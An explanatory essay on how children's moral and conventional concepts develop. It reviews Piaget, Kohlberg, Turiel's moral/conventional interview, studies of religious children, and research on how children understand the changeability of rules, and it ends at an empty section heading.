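# How Children's Moral Concepts Change: What Stays Fixed When the Facts Are Revised

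## Concepts that describe and evaluate, and how they can change

Moral development is the branch of psychology that studies how people come to judge acts right or wrong, and why those judgments change between infancy and adulthood. Much of it goes back to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who published his interviews with children in 1932. In one comparison, one child makes a large ink stain by accident and another makes a very small one on purpose. *The development of intent-based moral judgment* (Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues, 2013) recounts that young children thought the accident was worse, while older children thought the deliberate stain was worse. Many later studies have also found that children judge less by outcomes and more by intentions as they get older.

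A verdict like this depends on an evaluative commitment, which is a standing judgment such as "spoiling other people's things is bad." It also depends on factual grounding, meaning the beliefs about the world that determine which acts the commitment applies to. Words such as "naughty," "steal" and "lie" both describe an act and condemn it. Often, though, a child can easily revise the factual beliefs and keep the commitment. A child who accuses a friend of stealing a coat, then learns that the coat was the friend's own, takes back the accusation but still thinks stealing is bad.

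The ink stains are harder to classify. The younger children had heard everything the older ones knew about the two stains. Whether somebody meant to make a stain is a fact, but the view that meaning to do it makes it worse is a moral opinion. Children might form that opinion only when they are older, or they might hold it all along but lose sight of the intention while thinking about the size of the stain.

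Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, list several ways in which moral views change with age. Children acquire new concerns, such as political rights or divine commands. They get better at weighing concerns that conflict. They also learn facts that let them apply an old concern to new cases. For example, young people who become aware of the structural causes of inequality tend to support economic redistribution more. Only in this last kind of change does the moral commitment plainly stay fixed while the factual beliefs used to apply it change.

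### Learning facts and changing concepts

The terms for distinguishing such changes come largely from research on how children learn science. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey separates belief revision from conceptual change. In belief revision, a person learns something new using concepts they already have, as when a child who knows what mammals are learns that aardvarks are mammals. In conceptual change, the concepts themselves reorganize. Carey (2000) argues in *Science Education as Conceptual Change* that preschoolers who insist that cars are alive have a different concept of life from adults, so what they believe may be true of their concept rather than simply a mistake about cars.

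A concept can split, as when Galileo divided a general notion of speed into average and instantaneous velocity, or when children divide an early concept of "not alive" into dead, inanimate, unreal and nonexistent. Concepts can also merge, as when children bring animals and plants together under "living thing" sometime between the ages of seven and ten. The core of a concept can also change. Preschoolers think a baby is essentially something small and helpless, but later they think it is essentially offspring and that its smallness and helplessness follow from that.

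According to the encyclopedia entry *Learning CONCEPTUAL CHANGE*, when a concept splits, the parent concept drops out because it was incoherent from the standpoint of the later theory. Adding subcategories is different, since someone who learns to tell spaniels from terriers still has the concept of a dog.

The standard example is weight and density. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, tested 78 children aged three to nine at schools in and around Cambridge, Massachusetts. They first checked whether the children could tell weight from size by asking them to predict which cubes would fit into a box and which would collapse a foam-rubber bridge. The children made 11 errors in 624 answers about the box. They did worse on the bridge, but no worse with small, heavy cubes or large, light ones than with the others, although a child who confused weight with size should have gotten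 those wrong.

The results for density were different. The children practiced sorting pieces of steel and aluminum into two "families." The pieces were then covered in yellow paper, so the children could judge only by weight and size, and some of the large aluminum pieces weighed more than the small steel ones. Of the three- and four-year-olds, 61 percent sorted by weight alone. Among the five- to seven-year-olds, the most common pattern was to account for size with some pieces but not others. Half of the eight- and nine-year-olds sorted by density.

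Smith and colleagues looked at each child's answers across all the density tasks. Half of the youngest children gave no sign of having the idea "heavy for its size." But 83 percent of the five-year-olds and 75 percent of the six- and seven-year-olds answered as if they had a single concept that combined "heavy" and "heavy for its size." About a third of the oldest group still answered this way.

The argument rests mainly on the mixed answers. A child with no idea of density would never allow for size, and a child with a separate idea of density would allow for it whenever the question required it. The children in the middle allowed for it inconsistently. Following the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, Smith and colleagues deny that a concept combining weight and density is muddled in itself. The child's beliefs about objects and materials never require separating the two, so the confusion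 appears only when an adult poses a problem that does.

The evidence is limited. Each age group had only 12 to 18 children, and the comparison is between different children of different ages, so it doesn't show a concept splitting in any one child. Weight also intruded on judgments of density much more than density intruded on judgments of weight, though both errors should be about equally common if the two were one concept. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to context, since holding an object in each hand draws attention to plain weight. In support, they note that eight children whose answers on the density tasks fused weight and density also let density intrude on weight, and that seven of the eight had done a density task earlier in the same session. This explanation is reasonable but rests on very few children.

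### The claim that wrong first means forbidden

Piaget's account of early morality has the same form as the claim about weight and density. In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), Piaget argued that until about seven or eight, children have a single notion of law that is both moral and physical. On his account, they think the sun stays away at night partly because it is not allowed out, and that boats float because they have to. They treat a rule against lying as the same kind of law, which leaves no obvious place for intentions. A child who breaks the rule unwittingly has still broken it, much as a child who trips without being careless still falls.

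Piaget called this early morality heteronomous, meaning that its rules come from outside the child. In his words, "Right is to obey the will of the adult." He thought it arose because young children tend to treat the contents of their own minds as features of the world, and because adults give them commands whose reasons they cannot yet see. Children outgrow it by cooperating with other children. Among equals, they have to compare their own point of view with someone else's, so they begin to attend to what people intend. The later morality is autonomous and rests on mutual respect. Piaget's successors usually date it to between the ages of eight and ten, but he wrote that the two moralities broadly follow one another without forming definite stages. He also acknowledged that his case against parents lacked systematic study and relied on autobiography, psychoanalysis, and observations of families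 on trains on Sunday evenings.

Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, turned the outline into a full stage theory in the 1960s. He proposed three levels with two stages in each. At the preconventional level, children judge by punishment and obedience, and then by their own interests. At the conventional level, people judge by the approval of others, and then by the social order. At the postconventional level, they reason from principles of justice that can be used to challenge existing laws. Kohlberg held that everyone passes through the stages in the same order and skips none. He also argued that imitation could not explain moral growth, because adults are often immoral or illogical, yet some of their children reason well.

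For both Piaget and Kohlberg, a young child's "wrong" at first means roughly "forbidden" or "punished," and a properly moral concept develops later. But Killen and Smetana, in *Origins and Development of Morality* (2015), conclude that Piaget's account of early morality has not survived testing and that research never confirmed Kohlberg's fixed sequence. Elliot Turiel, whose work on rules did much to prompt this reassessment, argued that even young children distinguish morality from convention. Forbes, Kaufman and Killen (2024), in *Development of Moral Cognition*, add that the early theorists studied demographically narrow samples. Children do shift from judging by outcomes toward judging by intentions, but why they do so is still in doubt.

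Piaget, Kohlberg and Turiel are constructivists, who hold that children work out moral views from their own dealings with other people. Socialization theorists hold that parents and other adults lead children to adopt the values of their culture. Nativists hold that natural selection has equipped infants with a moral sense, which later learning elaborates.

These accounts overlap more than they once did, and a view about where morality comes from does not settle whether its concepts change. Piaget and Turiel agree that children construct morality but disagree about whether children ever confuse it with obedience. Nativism fits best with a continuity view, on which the moral concept is there early and what develops is memory, attention or the understanding of other minds. The best-known evidence for nativism is that infants of six and ten months reached for a puppet that had helped another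 rather than one that had hindered it. Forbes and colleagues point out that this is a social preference, not a judgment about what anyone ought to do. Dahl and Srinivasan note that researchers now also debate whether the infant findings replicate. David Barner and Andrew Baron included moral reasoning among the case studies in *Core Knowledge and Conceptual Change* (2016), a volume about which human concepts are innate and which ones people have to build.

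### Ways of testing what a verdict rests on

A child's moral judgment does not show what it is based on, so psychologists change the case and ask again. For example, an interviewer says that a school has no rule against hitting, or that the teacher there allows it, and asks whether hitting would still be wrong. A child who uses "wrong" to mean "forbidden" should say no. Dahl and Srinivasan report that three- and four-year-olds typically say yes and explain that hitting causes harm. The children's answer is strong evidence that they do not use "wrong" to mean "forbidden," but it does not by itself establish what they do mean, so interviewers also ask for reasons.

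Questions about how naughty an act is, or how much punishment it deserves, cannot replace this procedure. Killen and Smetana observe that people grade many things as good or bad without making a moral judgment, such as ways of brushing one's teeth or working out an algebra problem. A low rating therefore does not by itself show moral condemnation. This matters for the research on intentions, much of which relies on such questions.

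A researcher can also change the facts by asking the child whether the act would still be wrong if it hurt nobody or did some good. If the child's verdict changes, it depended on that fact, which psychologists call an informational assumption of the judgment. The commitment behind the verdict may still be the same. An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret, because the fact may have been irrelevant to the child, or the child may not have believed the stipulation and kept judging the world as he or she takes it to be.

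To test whether intentions affect children's moral judgments, researchers vary what an agent intends separately from what happens. Cushman and colleagues told four- to eight-year-olds about a boy who throws a ball at his mother's mirror but misses, so that the ball lands harmlessly in the box where it belongs, and about another boy who aims at the box but breaks the mirror. A child who condemns only the first boy is judging by the aim, and one who condemns only the second is judging by the damage. These judgments don't explain why a younger child overlooks the aim. The child may have no concept of wrongdoing that includes intentions, or may have one but struggle to keep track of what the boy was thinking. Cushman and colleagues favor a version of the first explanation, in which young children have not yet separated "wrong" from "deserves punishment." Other psychologists look for the explanation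 in children's memory and understanding of minds.

Finally, researchers can compare children who already hold different beliefs because they differ in age or grew up in different communities. This avoids asking anyone to imagine a fact they reject. But such groups seldom differ only in the belief being studied. Young people who know more about the causes of inequality may also have different parents, friends and politics, and any of these could explain their support for redistribution.

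An unchanged verdict under any of these procedures is weaker evidence than it looks. Piaget and his collaborator Bärbel Inhelder asked children to make a clay ball that would weigh the same as a ball of wax, and some children made it the same size. Smith and colleagues point out that children could do this because they have no concept of weight, because size and weight are one concept for them, or because they fully distinguish the two but believe that bigger things are always heavier. The researchers' own results suggest that the last explanation fits best, but the clay-ball task could not have distinguished it from the other two.

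Correct answers can mislead in the same way. Smith and colleagues gave children pairs of cylinders and asked whether one was made of "a heavier kind of stuff." A third of the five-year-olds answered correctly when both cylinders were made of the same material, but judged by weight alone when the materials differed. For the pairs they got right, they needed only to see that both cylinders were, say, brass, whereas an adult would give the same answer by thinking about density.

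A four-year-old and a fourteen-year-old who both say that hitting is wrong may or may not mean the same thing, and asking them about more cases of hitting will not help much if the hitting is always both harmful and forbidden. For weight and density, it helped to compare a large aluminum block with a small steel one that weighed less, because the aluminum block is heavier but the steel is denser. The moral equivalents are a harmful act that every authority permits and a harmless act that a rule forbids.

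## Moral rules and conventional rules in early childhood

In the 1970s, Elliot Turiel, a former student of Kohlberg's, built an interview around these two kinds of case in response to a difficulty in Kohlberg's theory. Kohlberg held that people fully separate morality from social convention only at the postconventional level. Turiel could not explain the move to that level as a separation of the two, and he found that children as young as four already told them apart.

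According to social domain theory, children build separate bodies of knowledge about morality, convention and personal choice because they meet them in different kinds of experience. A child who is hit, or who sees another child cry after being hit, can work out from the pain why hitting is wrong. But a child can't work out from pajamas alone that they are wrong for school, and has to learn what people there expect.

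### How the interview works

Psychologists call Turiel's interview the moral/conventional task. It begins with a short story about something familiar to young children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* uses a child who pushes another off a swing as an example of a moral offense and a child who wears pajamas to school as an example of a conventional one.

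The interviewer first asks whether the act was wrong. Children usually say yes to both stories, so this answer cannot separate them.

Children are then asked whether pushing would still be wrong if the school had no rule against it, or if the principal said there was none. Those who say yes are showing authority independence, the belief that an act stays wrong even if someone in charge permits it. Children typically say yes about the swing and no about the pajamas.

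The interviewer then asks whether it would be wrong for a child at a school in another country to push someone off a swing, and whether it would have been wrong long ago. These questions test generalizability, or whether the child thinks the act is wrong in other places and at other times. The circumstances have to be similar, since a child might reasonably excuse a push that saves someone from a falling branch. Again, children typically say yes about the swing and no about the pajamas.

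Researchers call these answers criterion judgments and score them together. They count a judgment as moral if the child says that the act is wrong, that nobody's permission would change this, and that it would also be wrong elsewhere. They count it as conventional if the child says that the act is wrong but that permission or a change of place would make it fine. Some answers fit neither category. For example, a child might think that no human can permit an act but that it is wrong only for members of one religion.

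Finally, the interviewer asks why the act is wrong. A reason counts as moral if it mentions harm, injustice or someone's rights, and as conventional if it mentions custom, what people expect, the need for order, what the teacher said or the chance of punishment. Researchers record the reasons separately from the criterion judgments, so they can see when a child calls pushing wrong everywhere but explains only that the pusher will get in trouble.

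"Moral" here classifies a judgment as moral rather than, for example, legal or aesthetic. It does not mean that the judgment is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, social domain theorists sometimes overlook this distinction and write as if they had shown a judgment to be true when they have only classified it.

A conventional judgment also involves an evaluative commitment. The child who disapproves of wearing pajamas to school thinks that people should dress as their school expects. Conventional and moral judgments differ in the facts they depend on. The principal can make pajamas compatible with the child's commitment by changing what the school expects. A commitment against hurting people rules out pushing because pushing hurts, which the principal can't change.

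### One idea of wrong or two

Researchers ran this interview many times between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. The moral offenses they asked about included unprovoked hitting, stealing and destroying someone else's property. The conventional offenses included chewing gum in class, talking without raising a hand and calling the teacher by her first name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the answers overwhelmingly matched Turiel's predictions, and most children responded differently to the two kinds of offense by age four, often earlier.

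When a school drops its rules, four-year-olds stop objecting to the pajamas but still object to the swing. This conflicts with Kohlberg's theory, which Turiel called a "differentiation" model because it holds that children have a single idea of wrong until about six and only later divide it into morality and convention, much as they learn to separate weight from density. A child with only one idea of wrong should drop both objections.

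There is some evidence against one reply Kohlberg's defenders could make, that children have a single scale of naughtiness and assume the naughtiest acts stay wrong whatever a teacher says. Smetana, Rote and colleagues (2012), in *Developmental Changes and Individual Differences in Young Children's Moral Judgments*, interviewed 70 middle-income American children three times over a year, starting when they were between two and a half and four. At the first interview, the children distinguished moral from conventional offenses on every criterion except how much punishment the offender deserved, where only the older children did. If the younger children had been relying on a scale of naughtiness, the difference should have appeared in their views on punishment too. The punishment question had only three possible scores, though, so it could have missed a small difference.

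### Between the ages of two and four

Even if four-year-olds have two ideas of wrong, they may have started with one and divided it earlier than Kohlberg thought. Judith Smetana, one of Turiel's main collaborators, studied preschoolers' judgments in 1981. Her work then and later suggested that children understand some of the criteria for telling moral rules from conventional ones sooner than others.

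The clearest evidence on this comes from a companion paper, *Reciprocal Associations Between Young Children's Developing Moral Judgments and Theory of Mind* (Smetana, Jambon and colleagues, 2012), which appears to draw on the same 70 children. The children saw drawings of a child hitting, shoving or teasing another child, or calling them names. The interviewers asked the same questions in the same order about each drawing, and scored an answer 1 if it fitted the moral pattern and 0 if it did not. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

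| Question | Average age 3 years 5 months | 3 years 10 months | 4 years 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it OK or not OK? | 93 | 96 | 98 |
| Would it be OK if the teacher didn't see? | 80 | 86 | 92 |
| Would it be OK if no one had ever told the child it was wrong? | 87 | 86 | 90 |
| Would it be OK if all the teachers said that kids could do it? | 69 | 65 | 63 |
| Would it be OK at home or at another school? | 81 | 86 | 87 |

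These are high scores for such young children, but on the fourth question, about a third of the answers at every age allowed that the teachers could make it OK to hit or tease someone. The second question, which Smetana and colleagues use to measure authority independence, asks only whether the act would be OK if the teacher didn't see it. A child who says no has shown that "wrong" means more than "likely to get me caught," but not that a teacher's permission would make no difference. The fourth question, about all the teachers, comes closest to testing the effect of permission, and the children did worst on it and did not improve.

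Children who did better on tests of theory of mind, the understanding that other people have desires and beliefs of their own, were more likely six months later to say that the teachers could make the act OK. In one test, a child who has found a toy inside a Band-Aid box has to say what someone who has never looked inside would expect to find. Smetana and colleagues take the result as a sign of more flexible judgment, so giving way to the teachers may not mean that a child is immature. Perhaps these children imagined that the teachers had a good reason, such as a game in which everyone agrees to be shoved, but the interviewers did not ask about that.

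The influence also seemed to run the other way. Children who held more firmly that the acts were wrong even when the teacher didn't see them did better on the theory-of-mind tasks six months later. Smetana and colleagues suggest that trying to understand why people hurt each other may help children learn about minds. But this is a correlation over time in a small group, and something else about the children or their families could explain it.

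A study from Munich offers the best evidence that children's early idea of wrong might split into moral and conventional kinds. *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances from 2.5 to 3.5* describes the study, which tested 93 children at two and a half and again at three and a half. The children watched puppets hurt someone, destroy someone's property or sort objects incorrectly. The researchers asked them whether each act was acceptable and noted whether they protested unprompted.

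At two and a half, the children who judged moral offenses strictly generally judged conventional offenses strictly too, with a correlation of 0.78. A year later the correlation had fallen to 0.30. Stricter judgments of conventional offenses at two and a half also predicted stricter judgments of moral offenses at three and a half, with a path coefficient of 0.48 after allowing for the other measures in the model. This is roughly what one would expect if toddlers had a general idea of "not allowed" and separated harm from it around their third birthday.

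Another possible explanation is that some two-year-olds may say "not OK" to almost anything, whatever they think of it, which alone would make the two sets of judgments correlate. The correlation also doesn't show whether the average child judged harm more severely than bad sorting, because it compares children with one another. The protests suggest an earlier separation. Children who protested at moral offenses at two and a half tended to do so a year later (0.403), but their protests at conventional offenses were much less consistent (0.130). If both kinds of protest came from a single idea of "not allowed", it is hard to see why only one would persist. At most, the Munich results suggest that children are well on the way to separating moral from conventional rules by three and a half, years before Kohlberg expected.

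Children this age may also be developing the ability to connect their different reactions to wrongdoing. Paulus, Eilts and Essler also followed children from two and a half to three and a half, 84 of them at the first visit and 71 at the second. They recorded the children's arousal when someone came to harm or lost property, their protests, their evaluations of the act and their views on punishment. These reactions were mostly unrelated in the toddlers. A year later they were more closely related, and the children responded more consistently across scenarios. A two-year-old who gets upset about a broken toy but calls the breakage "OK" may therefore have only part of an adult's response to wrongdoing.

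Older preschoolers are still learning to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Hardecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) had children watch people break the rules of a game or treat someone unfairly. Three-year-olds and five-year-olds protested at both, but the five-year-olds distinguished more clearly between them. Kaßecker (2020), in *The prosocial roots of children's developing morality*, concludes that 18-month-olds already have some expectations that differ for moral and conventional acts. However, these expectations are about what people will do, and a child can be surprised by an act without thinking it wrong.

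### Whether emotion draws the line

Turiel emphasized reasoning about consequences, but being hit and seeing another child cry are also upsetting. Some researchers think children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones mainly because of this upset. The philosopher Shaun Nichols has proposed that people have a set of rules about what is acceptable and treat a violation as moral when it also arouses strong feeling.

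Yucel, Hepach and Vaish (2020), in *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, looked for such feelings at the age when children first make the distinction reliably. They showed videos to 32 three-year-olds, 34 four-year-olds and 64 undergraduates while measuring their pupils, which widen with arousal. Every video ended with one woman starting to destroy a drawing or clay sculpture in front of another woman. In one version, the narrator had explained that the work belonged to the second woman and that only she was allowed to destroy it. In the other, the work belonged to nobody, and the rule was to destroy it with a ruler or a block instead of by hand.

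In all three age groups, viewers' pupils responded differently to the two offenses. Viewers also looked longer at the woman whose work was being destroyed than at the woman who was only a bystander, although neither showed any emotion. Since the closing scene was the same, the difference must have come from what the viewers knew about ownership and the rules. One weakness is that the researchers measured pupils at different points in the two versions, when the first woman reached for the work in one and when she began to destroy it by hand in the other.

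Some evidence suggests that feeling accompanies the distinction from about age three, but these results do not show which comes first. A child may get upset because she already understands that the drawing belongs to someone, or she may learn that taking people's things is wrong partly by getting upset. Yucel and colleagues accept that their findings fit either account. They also point to studies in which seven-year-olds judged unfamiliar acts more harshly after hearing emotional testimony against them, which suggests that feelings can sometimes lead children to treat a rule as more serious than a convention.

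### What the pooled studies add

Yoo and Smetana pooled several decades of this research in a 2022 meta-analysis, which helps because small studies of toddlers can mislead. Their main analysis used 95 effect sizes from 18 studies, with 2,707 children in total. They then estimated some missing correlations so they could include another 28 studies, bringing the total to 248 effect sizes and 4,469 children.

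The average difference between children's judgments of moral and conventional offenses was moderate, and it appeared for every type of judgment. Children were more likely to say that moral offenses were wrong whatever the rules or authorities said, that moral rules held elsewhere, and that nobody could change them. They also judged moral offenses less acceptable and more deserving of punishment, but these differences were smaller. This is a second reason to doubt that children are simply ranking acts by naughtiness. If they were, the difference should be at least as large for punishment as for whether a rule holds at other schools.

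Older children distinguished moral from conventional rules more sharply than younger ones did. When Yoo and Smetana analyzed the types of judgment separately, however, age affected only the criterion judgments, not how much more unacceptable or punishable the children thought moral offenses were. This suggests that children keep learning, well after age four, which rules depend on someone's authority.

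The average result in the meta-analysis was moderate, weaker than the near-unanimous results that summaries of the early studies describe. Results also varied with which moral and conventional rules researchers asked about. The children were 7.3 years old on average, so the meta-analysis is better evidence about schoolchildren than about the preschoolers Turiel and Kohlberg disagreed about.

Children of the same age also differ from each other. *Individual Differences in Prototypical Moral and Conventional Judgments*, a study of 101 children aged four to six, found the usual distinction between moral and conventional rules, but children varied considerably in how sharply they drew it. Those whose teachers described them as proactively aggressive, meaning they used aggression to get what they wanted, tended to draw it less sharply. The study does not establish whether a weaker grasp of the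 distinction makes children more aggressive.

### If God had made no rule

A principal is a fairly weak authority, since children know that principals have bosses and that other schools have different rules. A child could therefore think that pushing stays wrong whatever the principal says, because some higher authority forbids it. For a devout child, the highest authority is God, so we can test whether "wrong" means "forbidden" by asking the child whether the act would still be wrong if God had never forbidden it.

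In *God's Word, Religious Rules* (1993), Larry Nucci and Turiel interviewed 64 Amish-Mennonite children aged 10, 12, 14 and 16 about four moral rules and seven nonmoral rules of their religion. They asked whether religious authorities could change each rule, whether the act would be wrong for people of other religions, and whether it would be wrong if God had said nothing about it. In a second study, they asked 64 Conservative and 32 Orthodox Jewish children the same kinds of questions.

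The children thought the moral offenses would be wrong even if God had made no rule against them, and wrong for outsiders as well. They explained this in terms of justice and human welfare. They thought the nonmoral rules depended on God's word and did not apply to outsiders, and they justified them by appealing to the rule itself. Their answers differed somewhat by denomination and age, but the children distinguished between the two kinds of rule even though they believed God had made both.

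The children said that religious authorities could not change the moral rules, but they said the same of some nonmoral rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Orthodox Jewish children in particular judged various religious offenses to be wrong independently of authority, but did not judge them wrong for everyone. Turiel's scoring has no category for this combination of judgments.

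They make sense, though, given what the children believe. If God made a rule, a rabbi or a congregation has no power to repeal it. The child's answer depends on an informational assumption about who made the rule. A child can think that humans cannot change a dietary law and still believe that God could have chosen not to make it. For these children, then, authority independence with respect to a human leader is a poor test of whether they see a rule as moral, and the question about God is a better one.

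Nucci and Turiel asked another 64 children, who were Dutch Reform Calvinists, an even harder question: whether God could make a harmful act right by commanding it. A child who answers no may think harm is wrong regardless of God's will, or may be unable to take the story seriously because they believe a good God would never give such a command. It is harder to imagine that God recommended stealing than that God said nothing about it.

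*The Role of Religion in the Domain Theory of Moral Development* (1997), a dissertation, found the same basic distinction between moral and conventional rules among 51 Orthodox Jewish adolescents. Most of them thought that ordinary moral rules of their religion applied to others and did not depend on the word of God. The interviews also covered two religious rules that appear to conflict with secular moral ideals, where the two kinds of rule are much harder to separate.

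Nucci later concluded that even for deeply religious children, morality stems from criteria that do not depend on God's word. The evidence supports this fairly well as a description of how the children judge now, but is much weaker as support for a claim about where their morality came from. A child may have learned to care about other people's welfare from Bible stories and sermons, and still care when an interviewer asks her to imagine that God had made no rule. The youngest children in the Amish-Mennonite group were ten, so they had already had a decade of religious upbringing.

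### The trouble with schoolyard offenses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists studies that found the same pattern in people from toddlers to adults, in several nationalities and religions, and in children with developmental disorders, including autistic children. The distinction is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to American preschools.

Almost all of these studies, however, used the same sort of story. The researchers chose acts that were familiar to children and that they themselves thought plainly broke either a moral rule or a conventional one. The moral offenses were hitting and stealing, and the conventional ones were breaches of classroom manners. Researchers used such stories even with adults. The psychologist James Blair asked incarcerated psychopaths, some of whom had committed murder, about offenses of this kind.

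Testing more groups with these stories is a good way to find out whether people everywhere distinguish hitting from chewing gum, but not what else they would group with hitting. In nearly every moral story, someone suffers an obvious harm that is also unfair and violates their rights. A child who gives the moral pattern of answers might be responding to the harm, the unfairness, the rights violation, or some simpler feature such as the victim's tears. The conventional stories concern minor matters that few American adults care much about, so they leave out rules that a community regards as sacred.

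Social domain theorists revised their definition of morality as their research progressed. Turiel and colleagues described moving back and forth between using a working definition to design interviews and using the results to improve the definition. Over time the definition grew from justice to include rights and welfare, and later fairness and equality. Sciences often proceed this way, but the method works only if researchers include cases that could prove them wrong. Hindu residents of an Indian temple town gave something like the moral pattern for acts that seemed harmless to Americans, and some adults have departed from it when asked about grave harms such as slavery.

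### Do the questions identify moral judgments?

Even if every child gave the expected answers about swings and pajamas, we would still need a reason to call the judgment about the swing a *moral* judgment. Turiel took his criteria from philosophers who were trying to define morality. R. M. Hare had argued that moral rules must be universalizable, meaning they cannot mention particular people by name. Turiel turned this into questions about other places and times. Alan Gewirth had argued that nobody can escape a moral requirement by appealing to what they want or what an institution allows. Turiel turned this into questions about rules and permission.

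These philosophers never agreed on what makes a judgment moral. Alasdair MacIntyre argued that many moral judgments are not universalizable, and followers of Wittgenstein denied that everything we call moral shares any single feature. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Turiel did nothing to settle these disputes. He picked some of the contested criteria and treated them as marks of moral judgment. Smetana herself once described these criteria as dimensions "hypothesized to differentiate" moral from conventional rules.

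One could defend Turiel by arguing that moral judgment is a natural kind, a category that exists in nature whether or not anybody has defined it correctly. Gold is the usual example. People could recognize clear samples of gold long before chemists discovered what those samples had in common and what lookalikes such as pyrite lacked. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that such discoveries are a matter for science and don't require people to agree on a definition of gold beforehand.

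Daniel Kelly and colleagues sketched a parallel defense of Turiel in 2007, and the philosophers Victor Kumar and Stephen Stich later developed it in more detail. Turiel began with clear examples of moral judgment, such as a child's condemnation of unprovoked hitting, and clear examples of conventional judgment. He found that people who make moral judgments usually think the act is wrong regardless of authority, and also wrong in other places and at other times, while people who make conventional judgments usually think none of these things. If a psychological law ties these features together, Turiel discovered what moral judgments are like and did not need to settle the meaning of "moral" first.

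The natural-kind defense is a good answer to the charge that Turiel's criteria were arbitrary. It can also accommodate a few exceptions, such as the answers of the Orthodox Jewish children, because, as Kumar notes, the features of a natural kind need to cluster only most of the time. But the defense requires that the features cluster across moral judgments in general, and the evidence comes mostly from schoolyard offenses, which may not be representative. Stich argues that the results with adults and graver offenses seriously challenge the defense. Others dispute the methods and analysis behind those results, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the question as open.

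Some researchers now doubt that morality is a natural kind. Hufendiek (2025), in *Questioning origins*, which is about the evolution of morality, goes further and argues that no purely descriptive concept of morality is available. On her view, anyone who sorts values into moral and merely conventional ones relies on ethical or metaethical assumptions, much as anyone who measures well-being relies on some view of what is good for people. Few would object to counting hitting as a moral matter, but a psychologist who counts a religious food law as clearly nonmoral makes an assumption that the people who keep the law may not share.

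Dahl and Srinivasan largely avoid this dispute. They observe that most theories accept that people care about authority, loyalty and purity as well as welfare and fairness, whether or not a given theory calls the first three moral concerns. Turiel's argument against Kohlberg depends only on the fact that young children stop objecting to pajamas when the rule against them is removed but still object to the push. What to call the second objection matters more when researchers use the same questions to decide whether a psychopath, or a Hindu widow's neighbor, is making a moral judgment.

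## How children's understanding of conventions changes

A four-year-old who says that a principal could allow pajamas at school already knows that some rules depend on what people decide. The child may still have little idea why people make these rules, who can change them, or why anyone should follow them. Psychologists have studied these questions mostly by asking about games, clothes and forms of address, whose rules could easily have been different.

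### The rules of marbles

Piaget began by studying marbles, which Swiss boys played by elaborate rules learned from other boys. He watched them play, then asked where the rules came from and whether a child could make up a new one. The younger children told him that adults or God had invented the rules and that it would be wrong to try to change them (Nobes and Pawson, 2003, *Children's Understanding of Social Rules and Social Status*). *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms* (Göckeritz, 2014) describes Piaget's view that these children would reject a change even if everyone accepted it. Children let players change a rule by common agreement only from about the age of ten.

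Piaget took this as support for his view of early morality as obedience to adults, but the interviews are weak evidence for it. Simply Psychology's *Piaget's Theory of Moral Development* notes that his samples were very small, that he did not standardize his questions, and that his data on rules came largely from boys because he thought girls' games, such as hopscotch, were too simple to study. Nobes and Pawson add that he asked some children whether they could change a rule themselves and asked others about a change that he proposed. He never reported whether their answers differed. He also asked only about rules the children had received from their elders, so a boy who said he couldn't change the rules of marbles may have thought that nobody could, or only that he couldn't.

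### Who may change a rule

Children's answers about whether a rule can be changed depend greatly on how the question is worded. Nobes and Pawson describe a 1983 study in which Davidson, Turiel and Black asked children, "Is it all right to change this rule?" For conventional rules, 89 percent said yes, compared with 18 percent for moral rules. When the question was "Could the children get this rule changed?", only 7 percent said yes for either kind.

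Nobes and Pawson followed this up with 129 London children aged four to nine. In one story, all the teachers at a school make a rule against talking in a quiet corner of the classroom, and in another version the children in a class make it. The interviewers then asked whether it would be OK for the adults, or for the children, to change the rule. The table gives the average percentage of "not OK" answers.

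| Who made the rule | Who wants to change it | Ages 4–5 | Ages 6–7 | Ages 8–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Adults | 57 | 35 | 27 |
| Adults | Children | 70 | 78 | 77 |
| Children | Children | 60 | 37 | 32 |
| Children | Adults | 61 | 40 | 35 |

From the age of six, children mostly said that adults could change a rule made by adults and that children could change a rule made by children. But they mostly said that children could not change a rule made by adults, and they opposed this almost as strongly as they opposed children changing rules against pushing or stealing. They thought adults had no more right to change a children's rule than the children who had made it.

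Piaget was therefore right that children think they can't change their elders' rules. But by age six, they think the people who made a rule can change it, and adults make most of the rules in a child's life. Nobes and Pawson call this a realistic view of how schools and families work.

The four- and five-year-olds did not clearly distinguish any of these cases, which leaves some room for Piaget's view of younger children. But the children may have found the questions too hard, as Nobes and Pawson acknowledge. Hardecker, Schmidt and Tomasello (2017), in *Children's Developing Understanding of the Conventionality of Rules*, avoided this difficulty by having children make rules instead of imagining them. They gave German children, in groups of three, a box of ropes, blocks and marbles. Half the groups had to invent a game. The other groups were given some time to find out how "the game" went,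 and then an adult taught each of them a game that one of the first groups had invented. The two sets of children therefore knew the same rules but had different beliefs about where the rules came from.

Each child then taught the game to a clumsy hand puppet, which broke a rule and later suggested changes. Where the rules came from made no detectable difference to how binding they seemed to the five-year-olds. When teaching the game, 73 percent of the inventors and 82 percent of the others used words such as "must" or "right," and about a third of each group used such words to protest when the puppet broke a rule. But the inventors were much more open to the idea that the rules could change, averaging 1.28 on a scale from −2 (never) to 2 (certainly), compared with 0.29 for the others.

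So a five-year-old can believe that a rule binds everyone who plays and also that the players could have a different one. Piaget thought children came to believe both only years later. It is less clear why inventing the rules helped. The children who invented them had taken part in an agreement, but they also knew how the rules had come about and had spent slightly more time with the game.

The seven-year-olds treated both kinds of rule as equally changeable, and they were stricter than the five-year-olds about the rules they had made themselves. Hardecker and colleagues suggest that older children see a rule as a commitment the group has made. Of the seven-year-olds who had made their own rules, 83 percent accepted a trivial addition to the game, such as tapping an object on the floor twice, but only 38 percent accepted a change to its goal. Among the five-year-olds who had made their own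 rules, 72 percent accepted each change. The older children may also have thought that a game with a new goal would no longer be the same game. If so, they were stricter because they better understood what each rule did.

### Changes that would hurt someone

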